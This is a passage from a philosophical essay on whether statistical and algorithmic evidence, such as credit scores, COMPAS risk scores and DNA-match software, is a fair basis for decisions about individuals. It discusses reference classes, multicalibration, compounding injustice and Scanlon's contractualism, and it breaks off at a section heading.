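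How bad a mistake is depends on who bears it. If courts convicted people because of statistics about their race or sex, the errors would keep falling on the same people, who cannot leave the group and might start avoiding the police or public places to protect themselves. When a witness has a poor view, the errors fall instead on whoever happens to resemble the culprit that day. Bolinger adds that a person who freely signs a false confession has less right to complain about the resulting mistake. This explains why some people would convict in the prison yard case but object if the statistic concerned an ethnic group.

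The rodeo example remains difficult for Bolinger. People choose to go to a rodeo, the group exists for one afternoon, and the example can specify that no further evidence will turn up. Both of her worries then largely disappear, yet it still seems wrong to make Alfred pay. She could reply that this reluctance is a mistake, and Zamir and colleagues' experiments make that reply more plausible.

### The Merit Argument

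A credit model has much in common with the count of prisoners. It matches an applicant with past borrowers who had similar features and reports what share of them defaulted. An argument of 2023, known as the Merit Argument, concludes that if such scores are purely statistical, nobody should allocate loans or other resources on the basis of the scores alone. It has five steps:

1. If a decision-maker should give a resource to a person who has a certain property, that property is what makes the person merit the resource. For a loan, the property might be that the applicant will repay.
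2. When deciding, the decision-maker must be justified in believing that the person has the property.
3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify that belief.
4. An algorithmic decision-maker with only purely statistical evidence therefore can't meet the requirement in step 2.
5. Such decision-makers should therefore not allocate resources on this evidence alone.

The third step relies on the theories of Smith, Enoch and the others, who disagree about what the count of prisoners lacks but agree that it is not enough to establish Hank's guilt. The second step is newer, and an example supports it. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a full-time job and has a file that shows who has one. The file is destroyed before the bank pays out, so the bank uses a model that guesses from other data who has a full-time job and is right 95% of the time. An applicant is still entitled to the loan because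 they have a full-time job, not because they probably have one. Buchak's analysis of blame then suggests that awarding a loan on merit, like blaming a thief, requires settling what the facts are.

The argument would also apply far beyond lending. A county that receives too many calls about child mistreatment to investigate them all might use a model to choose among them. Hannah's case scores 3 out of 10, meaning that 3 in 10 children with similar records suffer mistreatment, and the county drops it. A health agency short of eye specialists might screen diabetic patients with a system that reads retinal images as accurately as experts do. Harry scores 2 out of 10 for an eye disease that can blind him, and the agency tells him to come back in a year. On the Merit Argument, both decisions lack a proper basis. The paper defending the argument acknowledges that this is hard to accept in the eye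 clinic, and so treats the lack of a proper basis as an objection that gains in accuracy or efficiency can outweigh.

The problem is in the second step. Among the invented lender's 880 applicants who did not shop at the discount chain, 92% will repay, but that figure is a group statistic, just like the 25% for those who did. If the lender may lend only when it is justified in believing that the applicant will repay, it would have to refuse all 1,000, including the 900 who merit a loan, even though the rule is meant to protect applicants from unjustified refusals.

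Harry's case suggests a different account of merit. A specialist examination is meant to find out whether he has the disease, so the clinic cannot reasonably wait until it is justified in believing that he does. His claim to the examination depends on the size of his risk. Chiao makes a similar point about bail, where the court must decide whether an accused person is at elevated risk of fleeing, not whether he will flee. When the question is about risk, statistics bear on it directly. Hannah's family may still object that 3 in 10 was far too high to ignore, but that is an objection to where the county drew the line.

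A loan decision falls somewhere in between. The lender is making a bet, and it can charge for the risk or lend less without concluding that the applicant will default. But a refused applicant often takes the decision as a judgment about her reliability. To that extent Buchak's point applies, and the lender has a reason not to describe someone with a 25% risk of default as a person who doesn't pay her debts.

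### Software that identifies and software that predicts

Schmidt and colleagues reject the assumption in step 4 that software can supply only bare statistics. They compare two programs that US courts have used. COMPAS estimates how likely a convicted person is to commit another crime, and TrueAllele compares DNA samples.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court relied partly on a high COMPAS score when it sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the score described people like him, not him. A justice agreed but held that the sentence was legitimate because the judge also had information about him as an individual. Schmidt and colleagues side with Loomis about the score. If a man with a high score never reoffends, nothing needs explaining, so by Smith's test the score does not support the prediction that he will. They contrast the score with a mother's testimony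 that for years her son has been taking harder and harder drugs and getting into more and more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship.

Individual evidence and group statistics differ less than they seem to. The mother's testimony also relies on a generalization, since it supports the prediction largely because people in such a spiral usually get worse. COMPAS could include the same facts among its 137 inputs. Schmidt and colleagues grant that individual evidence is not necessarily reliable, and the psychiatrists in the Illinois parole study, who judged each man individually, did no better than the simple tally.

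Schmidt and colleagues make a better case for TrueAllele. In 2016 a court convicted Martell Chubbs of a 1977 murder in California, and only his DNA connected him to it. A first laboratory estimated that 1 in 10,000 Black people would match the traces from the scene. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. About 800,000 Black men lived in California at the time, so they put the odds that he was the source at 1 in 800,000 before the test. Multiplying these odds by TrueAllele's figure makes them about 2 trillion to 1 in favor.

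The laboratory's earlier figure would have led to the opposite verdict. If 1 in 10,000 men matched, about 80 men in the state would match by chance, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be only a little over 1%. A conviction on DNA alone therefore depends heavily on how the software calculates its figure. Schmidt and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the software's figure was right, and note that makers of such software usually keep their methods secret.

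Given that number, Schmidt and colleagues argue that the match gives normic support after all. If Chubbs was the source, one fact explains both his own profile and the trace at the scene. If he was not, explaining the match requires a second man and an enormous coincidence. Because the first explanation is better, a match with an innocent Chubbs would be abnormal. Critics can object that this only redescribes a very small probability as a bad explanation. Schmidt and colleagues answer that the two explanations also differ in their causes, since only the first traces the match to a single source.

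This reply doesn't help lenders much. The best explanation of a DNA match can be something the suspect did, but a default next year cannot explain where someone shopped last month. A long record might still give normic support to a prediction, because if a customer who has paid every bill for twenty years stops paying, people will ask what happened. So some features can probably meet Smith's standard, even though a score that reflects only how often similar people defaulted does not.

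### Being right over many cases

Chiao defends statistical judgment more broadly. The objection rests on what he calls the "Powerful Intuition", that showing something is true of many people like you is importantly different from showing it is true of you. He responds that courts always have some reason to want accurate verdicts, even if other values sometimes outweigh that reason. He agrees with Enoch and his co-authors that evidence should track the truth, but he looks at how often a method gets the right answer over many cases, while they ask what a court would have believed in one case if the facts had been different.

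Doctors judge a medical test by the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears, and the prison yard evidence can be judged the same way. If the court already knows that the attackers were in the yard, the rule "convict anyone who was there" catches all 99 of them and clears nobody. If everyone in a town of 9,900 people had also been under suspicion, the rule would still catch all 99 attackers but would wrongly convict only 1 of 9,901 innocent people. Chiao warns that a rule deserves no credit for clearing people whom nobody suspected, so how well the rule performs depends on what the court knew beforehand.

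The comparison helps lenders more than it helps Hank's prosecutor. The prosecutor's statistic is the same for every prisoner and gives no reason to pick Hank over anyone else. The discount-chain feature does distinguish between applicants, because future defaulters are more likely to have it. The lender has therefore tried to tell applicants apart, though one can still object that this is too crude a way to judge people.

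*Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further than Chiao and argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil judgment. Even people who reject that view can see the harm in refusing statistical evidence. Chiao recalls *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a man on death row in Georgia showed statistically that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed the analysis was sound but ruled against him because it did not show that any official had discriminated against him personally. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court refused to let 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, partly because their figures did not show that any particular woman had suffered discrimination.

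Both cases divided the Court five to four. Someone who thinks McCleskey should have won cannot object to credit scores merely on the ground that group statistics are no evidence about an individual, because the same principle would have defeated his claim.

### Which group?

Alfred, the spectator at the rodeo, belongs to more than one group. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a version of the story by Bolinger in which he is also a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Adapted to the figures used here, it looks like this:

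| Group | People at the rodeo | Paid | Chance that a member did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spectators | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |

(In the original only 10 people paid, which would settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, so one payer must be both, and Alfred is the only person who is.)

All three percentages are correct, and they give three different answers about Alfred. Using the most specific group, Canadian former Scouts, does not settle the question, because he is its only member at the rodeo and there are no data about it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever someone estimates the probability of a single event from a group of similar events, because any person resembles different people in different ways. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a trial judge sentenced a heroin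 courier partly on the amounts that other Nigerian couriers had carried through the same New York airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but nobody based an estimate on the amounts that other toll collectors had carried. An appeals court vacated the sentence because the evidence was not specific to him.

Kevin Johnson's dispute with American Express had the same structure, because the company grouped him by where he shopped and he grouped himself by his payment history.

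Machine learning does not remove the choice of group. Roth and Tolbert say that training a model amounts to finding groups automatically, and two models with the same overall accuracy can often disagree about the same person. If a hospital has two such models for predicting which patients will soon need readmission, and they would lead it to send nurses to different homes, following either one seems arbitrary. Roth and Tolbert accept that nothing can settle the question for a single individual, but they argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions, because one can then check its disagreements with other models.

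They rely on multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It starts with a list of groups, which may overlap, such as women, people under 30, renters, and everyone to whom the model gives a 20% risk. A model is multicalibrated for the list if, in every group on it, the average predicted risk is close to the share of people for whom the outcome occurred. A model that gives all of the invented lender's applicants a 10% risk is correct on average for the whole pool. But its prediction is much too low for the 120 shoppers at the discount chain, 25% of whom default, and slightly too high for the others, 8% of whom do.

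In principle, one can correct a model by finding a group for which its average prediction is wrong, shifting the predictions for that group's members by the size of the error, and then checking the other groups again. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end.

Roth and Tolbert use the same procedure on two models whose predictions differ. Suppose model A gives 200 of the lender's applicants a 20% risk of default and model B gives them 8%. The lender looks up similar past applicants and finds that 12% defaulted, so model A was 8 points too high and model B 4 points too low. Because the models were 12 points apart, at least one had to be wrong by 6 points or more, whatever the true rate was. The lender corrects both to 12%, which makes both more accurate and removes the difference between them. It then looks for the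 next large group on which they differ.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 records would be enough to bring the predictions of two fairly good models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people. Standard training does not do this, but a large lender has enough data to do it afterwards.

Multicalibration is a strong answer to an applicant who says that the lender compared her with the wrong people. It is a weaker answer for the remaining 5%, and it cannot help Alfred, because the method can only check groups large enough to measure. It also doesn't answer someone who objects to any comparison with other people, because a multicalibrated 12% still means that 12 in 100 people like her defaulted.

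### Income and ZIP code

Multicalibration also makes it harder to leave features out. To correct its predictions for women or for residents of a certain neighborhood, the model needs information about who belongs to the group. The better it fits every group on the list, the more it may rely on features that some people want to exclude.

Theories of naked statistical evidence are about whether statistics are enough to support a decision. They don't identify which features should not count. A lender that uses income relies on the default rate among people with that income, and it would reason the same way from ZIP code, sex or the word "god" in a loan request. If the objection to statistics rules out ZIP code, it also rules out income, which leaves the lender with little evidence. If the remedy is to add individual evidence, as the court did in *Loomis*, ZIP code can stay in the model.

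Individual evidence can be inadmissible too. An employer who secretly reads an applicant's letters to her doctor may learn that she is seriously ill. This evidence is about her in particular. It would satisfy Thomson because her illness caused the letters, Enoch because she would not have written them if she had been well, and Smith because it would take some explaining if they were false. Most people would still say the employer may not use it.

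Of the theories above, Bolinger's comes closest to sorting features into those that may count and those that may not, because it matters to her whether people chose to belong to a group and can leave it. But she uses these facts to decide who should bear the burden of errors, and she applies the same reasoning to eyewitnesses if their mistakes fall mainly on Black men. Writing later as Jorgensen, she developed this reasoning into an argument about the right to be treated as an individual.

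Roth and Tolbert illustrate the gap with the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian. He was walking through the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member, when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were. Roth and Tolbert say that she used the wrong reference class, because the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not. They allow that her guess might have been statistically reasonable if race had been the only distinguishing feature, but Franklin would have had just as much reason to resent it.

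## The objection that the prediction rests on past injustice

The woman who handed Franklin her coat check could guess from his race that he was staff only because generations of discrimination had kept most Black people out of clubs like hers, except as employees. Some lawyers and philosophers think such a history can make a true pattern an illegitimate ground for a decision. On this view, whether a feature should count depends partly on why it is predictive.

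### Adding to an earlier wrong

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the best-known statement of this objection, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) imagines Amy, whose partner beats her. Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, even if she leaves him, because abusers are especially likely to kill women who leave. A life insurer that prices by risk will therefore charge her more. The estimate is accurate and the insurer never hurt her, but by using the violence as its reason for raising her premium, the insurer adds to the harm she has already suffered.

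Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A decision-maker compounds a wrong by taking the wrong, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that deepens the harm. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts Hellman's example of a shop that opens near a competitor still struggling after a robbery. The new shop adds to the harm, but its owner compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the weakness it caused, was the reason for opening there.

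Few decisions rest on a wrong as openly as Amy's premium does, but many rest on the effects of one. In Hellman's examples, Aliyah went to an unjustly underfunded school and lacks the skills that employers want, and Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. Darnell's lender knows that judging by income excludes many Black applicants, so it switches to credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all of these too, since low pay makes bills harder to pay, the stress of discrimination harms health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

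More accurate data would not help Darnell, because he really does earn less. In other cases, injustice makes the data itself false. Managers may give women worse ratings than men who work equally well, for example, and a hiring model trained on those ratings then underestimates women. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) applies Hellman's idea to a system that chose patients for extra care by using their past health costs as a stand-in for future need. US health care had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A better measure of need would remove at least part of that problem.

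Hellman's principle gives a reason against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. She thinks a woman may leave a violent partner even if his violence comes from abuse he suffered himself. She allows that for employers and lenders, the principle may matter only for applicants who fall just short. She thinks the principle should prevail in Amy's case, but an insurer that spreads the cost of abuse over all its customers will lose some of them to cheaper rivals. Her solution is a law that binds all insurers, and she cites a 2015 article reporting that 42 states had laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind.

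### Nearly every predictor has an unjust cause

Critics object that the principle applies too broadly. Hellman herself suspects that discrimination affects whether people can pay their rent and utility bills on time, how long they stay in education and what work they do. A lender that removed every feature affected by past injustice would have almost nothing left to judge applicants by. Hellman can reply that she asks lenders only to give the injustice some weight, and that she does not want them to stop using data to reach people whom older methods excluded. But a reason that counts against nearly every feature gives a lender little help in choosing among them.

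Eidelson supports this point with the example of a prisoner who seeks early release. The state gives him a personality test that measures how prone he is to violence, and he scores badly because he was abused as a child. The trait the test measures would predict violence even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no special wrong in using the score, because the state is interested in the trait regardless of where it came from. In his view, the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Hellman replied that their intuitions on such cases may simply differ.

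Other explanations of what is wrong in Amy's case don't rely on compounding. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* proposes a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. Eidelson emphasizes the harm to a society when advantages follow race or sex. Such patterns feed stereotypes and concentrate hardship in the same neighborhoods and families, and he thinks they would be just as harmful if they had arisen innocently. If a bank relaxed its mortgage rules and many of the new borrowers then lost their homes, the change might deepen the pattern, and his objection, unlike Hellman's, would favor the old rules.

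Both alternatives focus on a decision's effects rather than its grounds. Neither explains why an applicant might accept a refusal based on one feature but resent the same refusal based on another.

### Crime forecasts and cameras

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) try to explain that difference without condemning every feature that has an unjust history. They compare two systems that tell police where to go. One forecasts crime from historical records and sends extra patrols to the areas with the worst figures. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to or near the scene.

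By some estimates, violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighborhoods in the United States as in white ones. Both the forecasts and the cameras will therefore lead police to send more officers to Black neighborhoods, where innocent residents will face more mistaken stops, arrests and shootings. Both also respond to crime that has unjust causes, such as segregation, so Hellman's principle counts against them equally. Yet the forecasts seem less fair to Loi and colleagues than the cameras do. Cameras may be worse for privacy, though, and the intuition that they are fairer would weaken if the city put most of them in Black neighborhoods.

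One explanation is the direction of cause and effect. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) distinguish predictive evidence, which concerns things that help cause an outcome, from diagnostic evidence, which the outcome produces. A violent childhood is predictive evidence of a later assault because it makes the assault more likely. A burglar's footprint in an apartment is diagnostic because the burglary caused it. Diagnostic evidence is often sensitive in the sense that Enoch and his co-authors defend, since without the burglary there would usually be no footprint.

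Suppose that discrimination lowers the incomes of a minority and that poverty leads some of its members to steal. If a court treats poverty as evidence of theft, an innocent member of the minority runs a higher risk of conviction than an innocent member of the majority. If the court relies on footprints, more members of the minority may still go to prison, but only because more of them stole. Di Bello and colleagues express the requirement in a formula, where "do" marks a value that someone sets, as in an experiment, instead of merely observing it:

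P(convicted | do(minority), do(innocent)) = P(convicted | do(majority), do(innocent))

Comparing only innocent defendants removes any difference that comes from actual guilt and leaves the risk that a defendant's group adds to the trial.

Diagnostic evidence can break this rule too. If segregation means that Black people live closer to high-crime areas, witnesses will more often see innocent Black people near a crime scene and mistake them for the culprit. Di Bello and colleagues would keep the testimony but adjust its weight according to the defendant's race, so that innocent people face equal risks. Many people would find this adjustment as objectionable as the unequal risks.

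But the distinction between predictive and diagnostic evidence does not explain the original comparison, as Loi and colleagues acknowledge. Police who send officers to a busy station or a large protest are also predicting where trouble will occur, and few people call that unfair. The distinction also does not help a lender choose among features, since all evidence about a future default is predictive.

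### Evidence in a world without the injustice

Loi and colleagues therefore propose a different question. Would the evidence still say something about the outcome in a nearby possible world, meaning one much like ours but without the relevant structural injustice? Structural injustice consists of lasting social processes, such as housing segregation, that put whole groups at an unfair disadvantage. The test has four steps:

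1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism and ask whether the evidence would still be relevant there.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

For crime forecasts, the mechanism in step 1 might be a long chain of causes. Redlining, the refusal of mortgages in neighborhoods that lenders marked as risky, helped to segregate cities. The segregated neighborhoods then lost investment, school funding and jobs, and poverty and crime followed. Several of these links are unjust, so the answer at step 2 is yes. At step 3, Loi and colleagues judge that without redlining and segregation, crime would probably be spread more evenly and last year's crime map would be a poor guide to this year's, so the forecasts fail the test.

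The objection does not apply to a forecast of theft at a train station, because crowds and distraction would attract pickpockets in a just city too. It also does not apply to a forecast based on a series of break-ins on one block over several nights, or to camera footage, since a camera would record who was at the scene in the same way in any society. Injustice may still help to explain why the crime happened there.

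Hellman counts injustice against a feature if it explains why a person has the feature, whereas Loi and colleagues count it only if it explains why the feature predicts the outcome. Suppose that women earn less than men because of discrimination. If a lender uses sex to predict repayment, discrimination explains why the prediction works, so sex fails Loi and colleagues' test. Hellman reaches a similar result in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, where she argues that courts should presume against using sex as a proxy when past injustice is the likely reason it predicts the outcome. If the lender uses income instead, discrimination explains why many women have little money, but not why people with little money find loans hard to repay. Hellman objects to using income too, but Loi and colleagues' test probably allows it.

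This makes the test much narrower than Hellman's principle, and some of her clearest cases fall outside it. Aliyah's lack of skills would make her less productive in a just world too, so under the test the employer may count it. Amy's case has no obvious answer, since in a world without domestic violence nobody would have a history like hers to check. Someone who is sure that the insurer wrongs Amy will think the test is incomplete.

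### Three reasons a drug might not work

Loi and colleagues apply the test to a scarce or expensive drug that a hospital wants to give to the patients it will help most. Some patients have a genetic variant that stops the drug from working properly. The variant would have this effect in any society, so the hospital may take it into account.

Other patients respond badly because they have type 2 diabetes, which is more common in deprived communities partly because healthy food and preventive care are harder to get there. Diabetes still passes the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the drug works for 60% of patients without diabetes and 40% of patients with it, and that 30% of people in a deprived district have diabetes, compared with 10% elsewhere. The drug then works for 54% of patients in the district and 58% outside it. In a fairer world the district's diabetes rate might also be 10%,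 which would close the gap between the two areas, but the drug would still work for only 40% of people with diabetes. A patient's address therefore fails the test, even though the hospital could use it, as it could use diabetes, to predict whether the treatment will succeed.

Patients with low incomes or unstable housing may also do worse, because they miss follow-up appointments or have nowhere to store the medicine, even though the drug works normally in their bodies. Poverty would no longer predict failure if everyone had equal access to care, so it fails the test. Loi and colleagues accept that refusing treatment compounds injustice both for these patients and for those with diabetes. They see a moral difference because transport, housing assistance or a case manager could make the drug effective for the poorer patients, but such help would not make it work better in someone with diabetes.

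That second consideration may explain much of what seems wrong in such cases. A patient's poor eyesight, for example, might keep her from reading the dosage instructions. Bad eyesight would cause the same trouble in a just world, so it passes the test, yet the hospital would be wrong to refuse her the drug instead of printing larger instructions. A hospital's ability to fix a problem easily seems to matter whether or not an injustice caused it.

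A hospital or city can sometimes use evidence that fails the test. Suppose that membership in a minority community predicts diabetes partly because of past and present injustice. Loi and colleagues think the injustice strengthens the case for using membership to offer people a place in a prevention program. Similarly, a city could respond to its crime map with better street lighting or mediation instead of more searches. Failing the test counts against using evidence to impose burdens and in favor of using it to provide help. When evidence passes, the test favors neither use. A blood alcohol reading, for example, can justify suspending a driver's license or offering treatment.

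Lending does not fit neatly into this scheme. Refusing someone a loan is not a punishment. Refusing them medicine isn't either, yet Loi and colleagues object to doing so on evidence that fails. By the same reasoning, a lender should hesitate to refuse someone because of a ZIP code but could use it to decide where to offer flexible repayment dates or free advice. Lending more money is not always supportive, as Eidelson's example of borrowers who lose their homes shows.

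### Four features in a credit file

Loi and colleagues directly judge only one credit feature, the ZIP code. They think ZIP codes predict repayment because they reflect racial inequality in access to wealth, and would not predict it without that inequality. The other judgments in this table come from applying their four steps to credit, without repayment data to confirm the mechanisms.

| Feature | Why it might predict default | Without the injustice | Verdict |
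|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | Segregation left some areas with little wealth | Little or no link | Fails |
| Missed payments | Poor money management, or continuing hardship | Some of the link would remain | Uncertain |
| Income | Less money left over for repayments | Most of the link would remain | Probably passes |
| Prior arrests | Lost work, or heavy policing of poor areas | The link would probably weaken | Probably fails |

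Loi and colleagues argue that earlier crimes fail the test if they predict new ones only because the person still lives under the same unjust pressures. Similarly, whether missed payments pass the test depends on why people miss them. Someone who forgets bills would forget them in a just society too. Someone who fell behind because discrimination kept their pay low, and who still has the same job, may default again for the same reason. A credit file records the late payments but usually not their cause.

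Loi and colleagues reject income as a predictor of whether a treatment will succeed, because in a fairer world poor patients could still get to their appointments. The link between income and loan repayment seems more secure, since repaying a loan takes money. But if a just society would also protect people from sudden losses of income, a low salary would predict default less strongly there than it does now. Whether income should count as evidence in lending then depends on how much equality justice requires, which political philosophers have long disputed.

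Unjust policing can make arrests either worse or better predictors. If police arrest innocent people in some neighborhoods, an arrest is weaker evidence that someone committed a crime, and fairer policing would make it stronger. But if the outcome being predicted is another arrest, heavy policing alone makes past arrests predictive, because the people officers watch most closely keep getting arrested. In lending, an arrest might predict default because it leads people to lose their jobs, and that could happen in a just society too.

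ZIP code is a clearer case, but still open to doubt. Even in a society without a history of segregation, housing prices would sort people by income, so an address might still have some predictive value. Suppose that living in a certain area now raises the predicted risk from 10% to 14%, and that in a just world it would raise it to 11%. Under a yes-or-no test, the ZIP code must either pass or fail. Loi and colleagues reject the crime map because its value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. Applied strictly to lending, that standard could exclude income as well, and the complaint against Hellman's principle would apply again.

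### Switching race on and off

Some causal definitions of fairness depend on whether a prediction would change if the person's race or sex were different. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this question rests on a mistake about what race and sex are.

In a causal diagram of the Berkeley admissions case that Bolinger discusses, one arrow runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher imagines sending every applicant to the same department, such as mathematics, and then changing only the sex on the application form. The calculation assumes modularity, which means that one link in the diagram can be altered without changing how the others work.

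Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that modularity reduces sex to a bodily trait, no different in kind from having size 8 feet. As a social status, sex includes what people expect of women, which subjects they steer women toward and how they value the work women do. On this account, many of the things that a diagram shows as effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman in that society. Discrimination against women is a distinctive wrong because it acts on those social meanings. Without them, treating women worse would be as arbitrary as treating people with large feet worse, but it would no longer be sex discrimination as we know it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams that show what makes up a social group, so that people can argue about which parts of its meaning ought to change.

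This criticism applies to the formula for fair trials, which sets a defendant's group and leaves everything else alone. Di Bello and colleagues only sketch an answer. They would represent race in the strength of the links between the other variables in the diagram, rather than as a variable of its own, and would then change those links.

The later test avoids the difficulty more successfully because it involves imagining a change to a process such as redlining, not to anyone's race. A critic could respond that redlining is just as entangled with everything else, so no one can imagine removing it while the rest of society stays the same. Loi and colleagues think this goes too far, because the way a camera forms an image or the body breaks down a drug does not depend on segregation, and people can reason about such mechanisms separately. That answer is convincing for cameras and drugs but less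 so for credit, where the mechanisms are wages, savings, house prices and family help, and injustice has shaped all of these together.

### How well anyone can know a just world

Loi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe a society without structural injustice, but they ask only for reasonable confidence about what would happen in one. Witnesses would almost certainly still see and report fleeing suspects, while ZIP codes would probably stop predicting who repays loans. Hellman similarly argues that a decision-maker should act on the best available evidence about what caused a pattern, and that the reason against using the pattern becomes stronger as an unjust cause becomes more likely.

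The invented lender cannot tell from its records alone why 25% of the discount chain's shoppers default, because two explanations fit its table exactly. The chain may have most of its stores in formerly redlined areas, where families have no savings to fall back on. In a just world, its shoppers would then default about as often as everyone else. Or its promotions may attract people who overspend, in which case the default rate would stay much the same.

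Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified, meaning that the data are compatible with more than one value of it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) addresses the same problem in COMPAS scores, using a sampling method to estimate counterfactual probabilities for race, age and sex. Those estimates concern a change to one person's characteristics, which departs much less from the real world than a history without segregation does. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) reports machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's argument that causal methods often require assumptions nobody can support when a model uses very many features.

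Research can narrow the explanations. The lender could compare shoppers with equal savings in different neighborhoods, and if the difference in default disappeared, missing wealth would become the more likely cause. The lender would still have to find out why the savings were missing and whether a just society would have supplied them. If its model combined hundreds of features, it would have to do this for each one, and for combinations whose mechanism nobody has described. Two conscientious lenders with the same records could reach opposite conclusions about the discount chain, and an applicant refused by one of them could not show from those records which was right.

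## The view that grounds must be acceptable to the people judged

The shopper whom the hypothetical lender refuses could object that nobody can expect her to accept "people who shop there often default" as a reason for turning her down. On this view, a ground may count only if the person judged could accept it, or at least could not reasonably reject it. The objection does not depend on where the pattern came from, so it would hold even in a society with no history of injustice. It would also hold if statistics were good evidence about her.

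### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the strongest objection any single person has to it with the strongest objection any single person has to the alternatives. Many people's small objections do not add up to a large one. In Scanlon's example, a worker named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do it however many millions are watching, because no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's pain.

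The same comparison favors the discount chain's shoppers. If the lender ignores where people shop, each shopper saves $9 and each other customer pays $1.23 more, so each shopper has more at stake than any other customer. But using missed payments also concentrates the cost on a small, risky group, so comparing the size of the burdens would protect people with bad payment records just as well.

Scanlon's account of choice helps distinguish the two cases. He imagines city officials who have to move hazardous waste, so they fence the site and warn everyone to stay away. Someone who goes in out of curiosity has a weaker complaint than someone who wasn't warned, because he had a good opportunity to avoid the harm. Borrowers have a similar opportunity with missed payments because they know lenders look at them, but Kevin Johnson could not have known that a shopping trip might reduce his credit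 limit.

John Rawls asked the narrower question of how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality may use political power over one another. His answer was public reason, the practice of defending basic laws with reasons that all free and equal citizens could share. In 2018 Binns applied public reason to algorithms. He argues that reasonable people will always differ about whether such a system is reliable enough and whether it is morally sound, so a bank or public agency should justify its decisions by principles that the people affected share.

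This applies to evidence as well as to values. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, recounts that when the press attacked American Express for using shopping data, a spokesperson answered that "it's purely math". On Binns's account, a customer could reasonably ask why a correlation that nobody can explain is good enough to act on, and the company would owe an answer.

Rawls meant public reason to apply to constitutions and matters of basic justice. That covers a parole board but may not cover a furniture shop that lets customers pay later. Defenders of the view can reply that credit, insurance and jobs shape people's opportunities, and that legislators use public power when they decide which features a private lender may use.

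In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue that decision-makers owe people due consideration, both in how they form beliefs and in how they act on them. A parole board that follows an opaque system cannot tell which considerations produced the score, so it may fail in this duty even if the score is accurate. Grant, Behrends and Basl treat this as a weighty reason against opaque systems. The duty also goes beyond a legal requirement to state reasons, because a board could truthfully state bad reasons.

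### Reasons not to act on a reason

Information that fails these tests can still be true and useful. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a kind of reason that fits this situation, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only for the son's sake. He is considering a private school, but if he pays for it he cannot leave his job to write a book. The book is a real reason against the school and matters to him as much as it did before the promise, but the promise is a reason to leave it out when he decides.

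An ordinary reason can be outweighed by other reasons. A lender with only an ordinary reason to ignore religion could use religion whenever the prediction was strong enough, but a lender with an exclusionary reason could not, however strong the prediction. Hellman's reason against compounding injustice is ordinary, since she allows other reasons to outweigh it. So are the extra penalties that Schurz would add to a decision-maker's utilities.

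Exclusionary reasons can rule out a fact for some purposes but not others. Rule 404, for instance, bars evidence of an earlier crime only when it is offered to show character. Similarly, a lender might have to ignore a customer's age when setting her interest rate but could still check that she is old enough to sign a contract.

Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons not to act on a fact, but a person may still know the fact and think about it. A loan officer can know that an applicant is Catholic and set that aside when deciding on the loan. It is less clear what setting a fact aside would mean for a statistical model.

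Some critics of Raz suspect that reasons which seem to exclude other reasons only outweigh them. For example, almost everyone would want a hospital to consider a patient's sex if a dose that is safe for men harmed women. A defender can answer that the reason for ignoring sex in hiring never applied to medicine. This is plausible, but it shows that the logical form of an exclusionary reason is not enough to identify the excluded features. We also need an account of which features a person could reasonably object to, and in which decisions.

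### Five standards and where they fail

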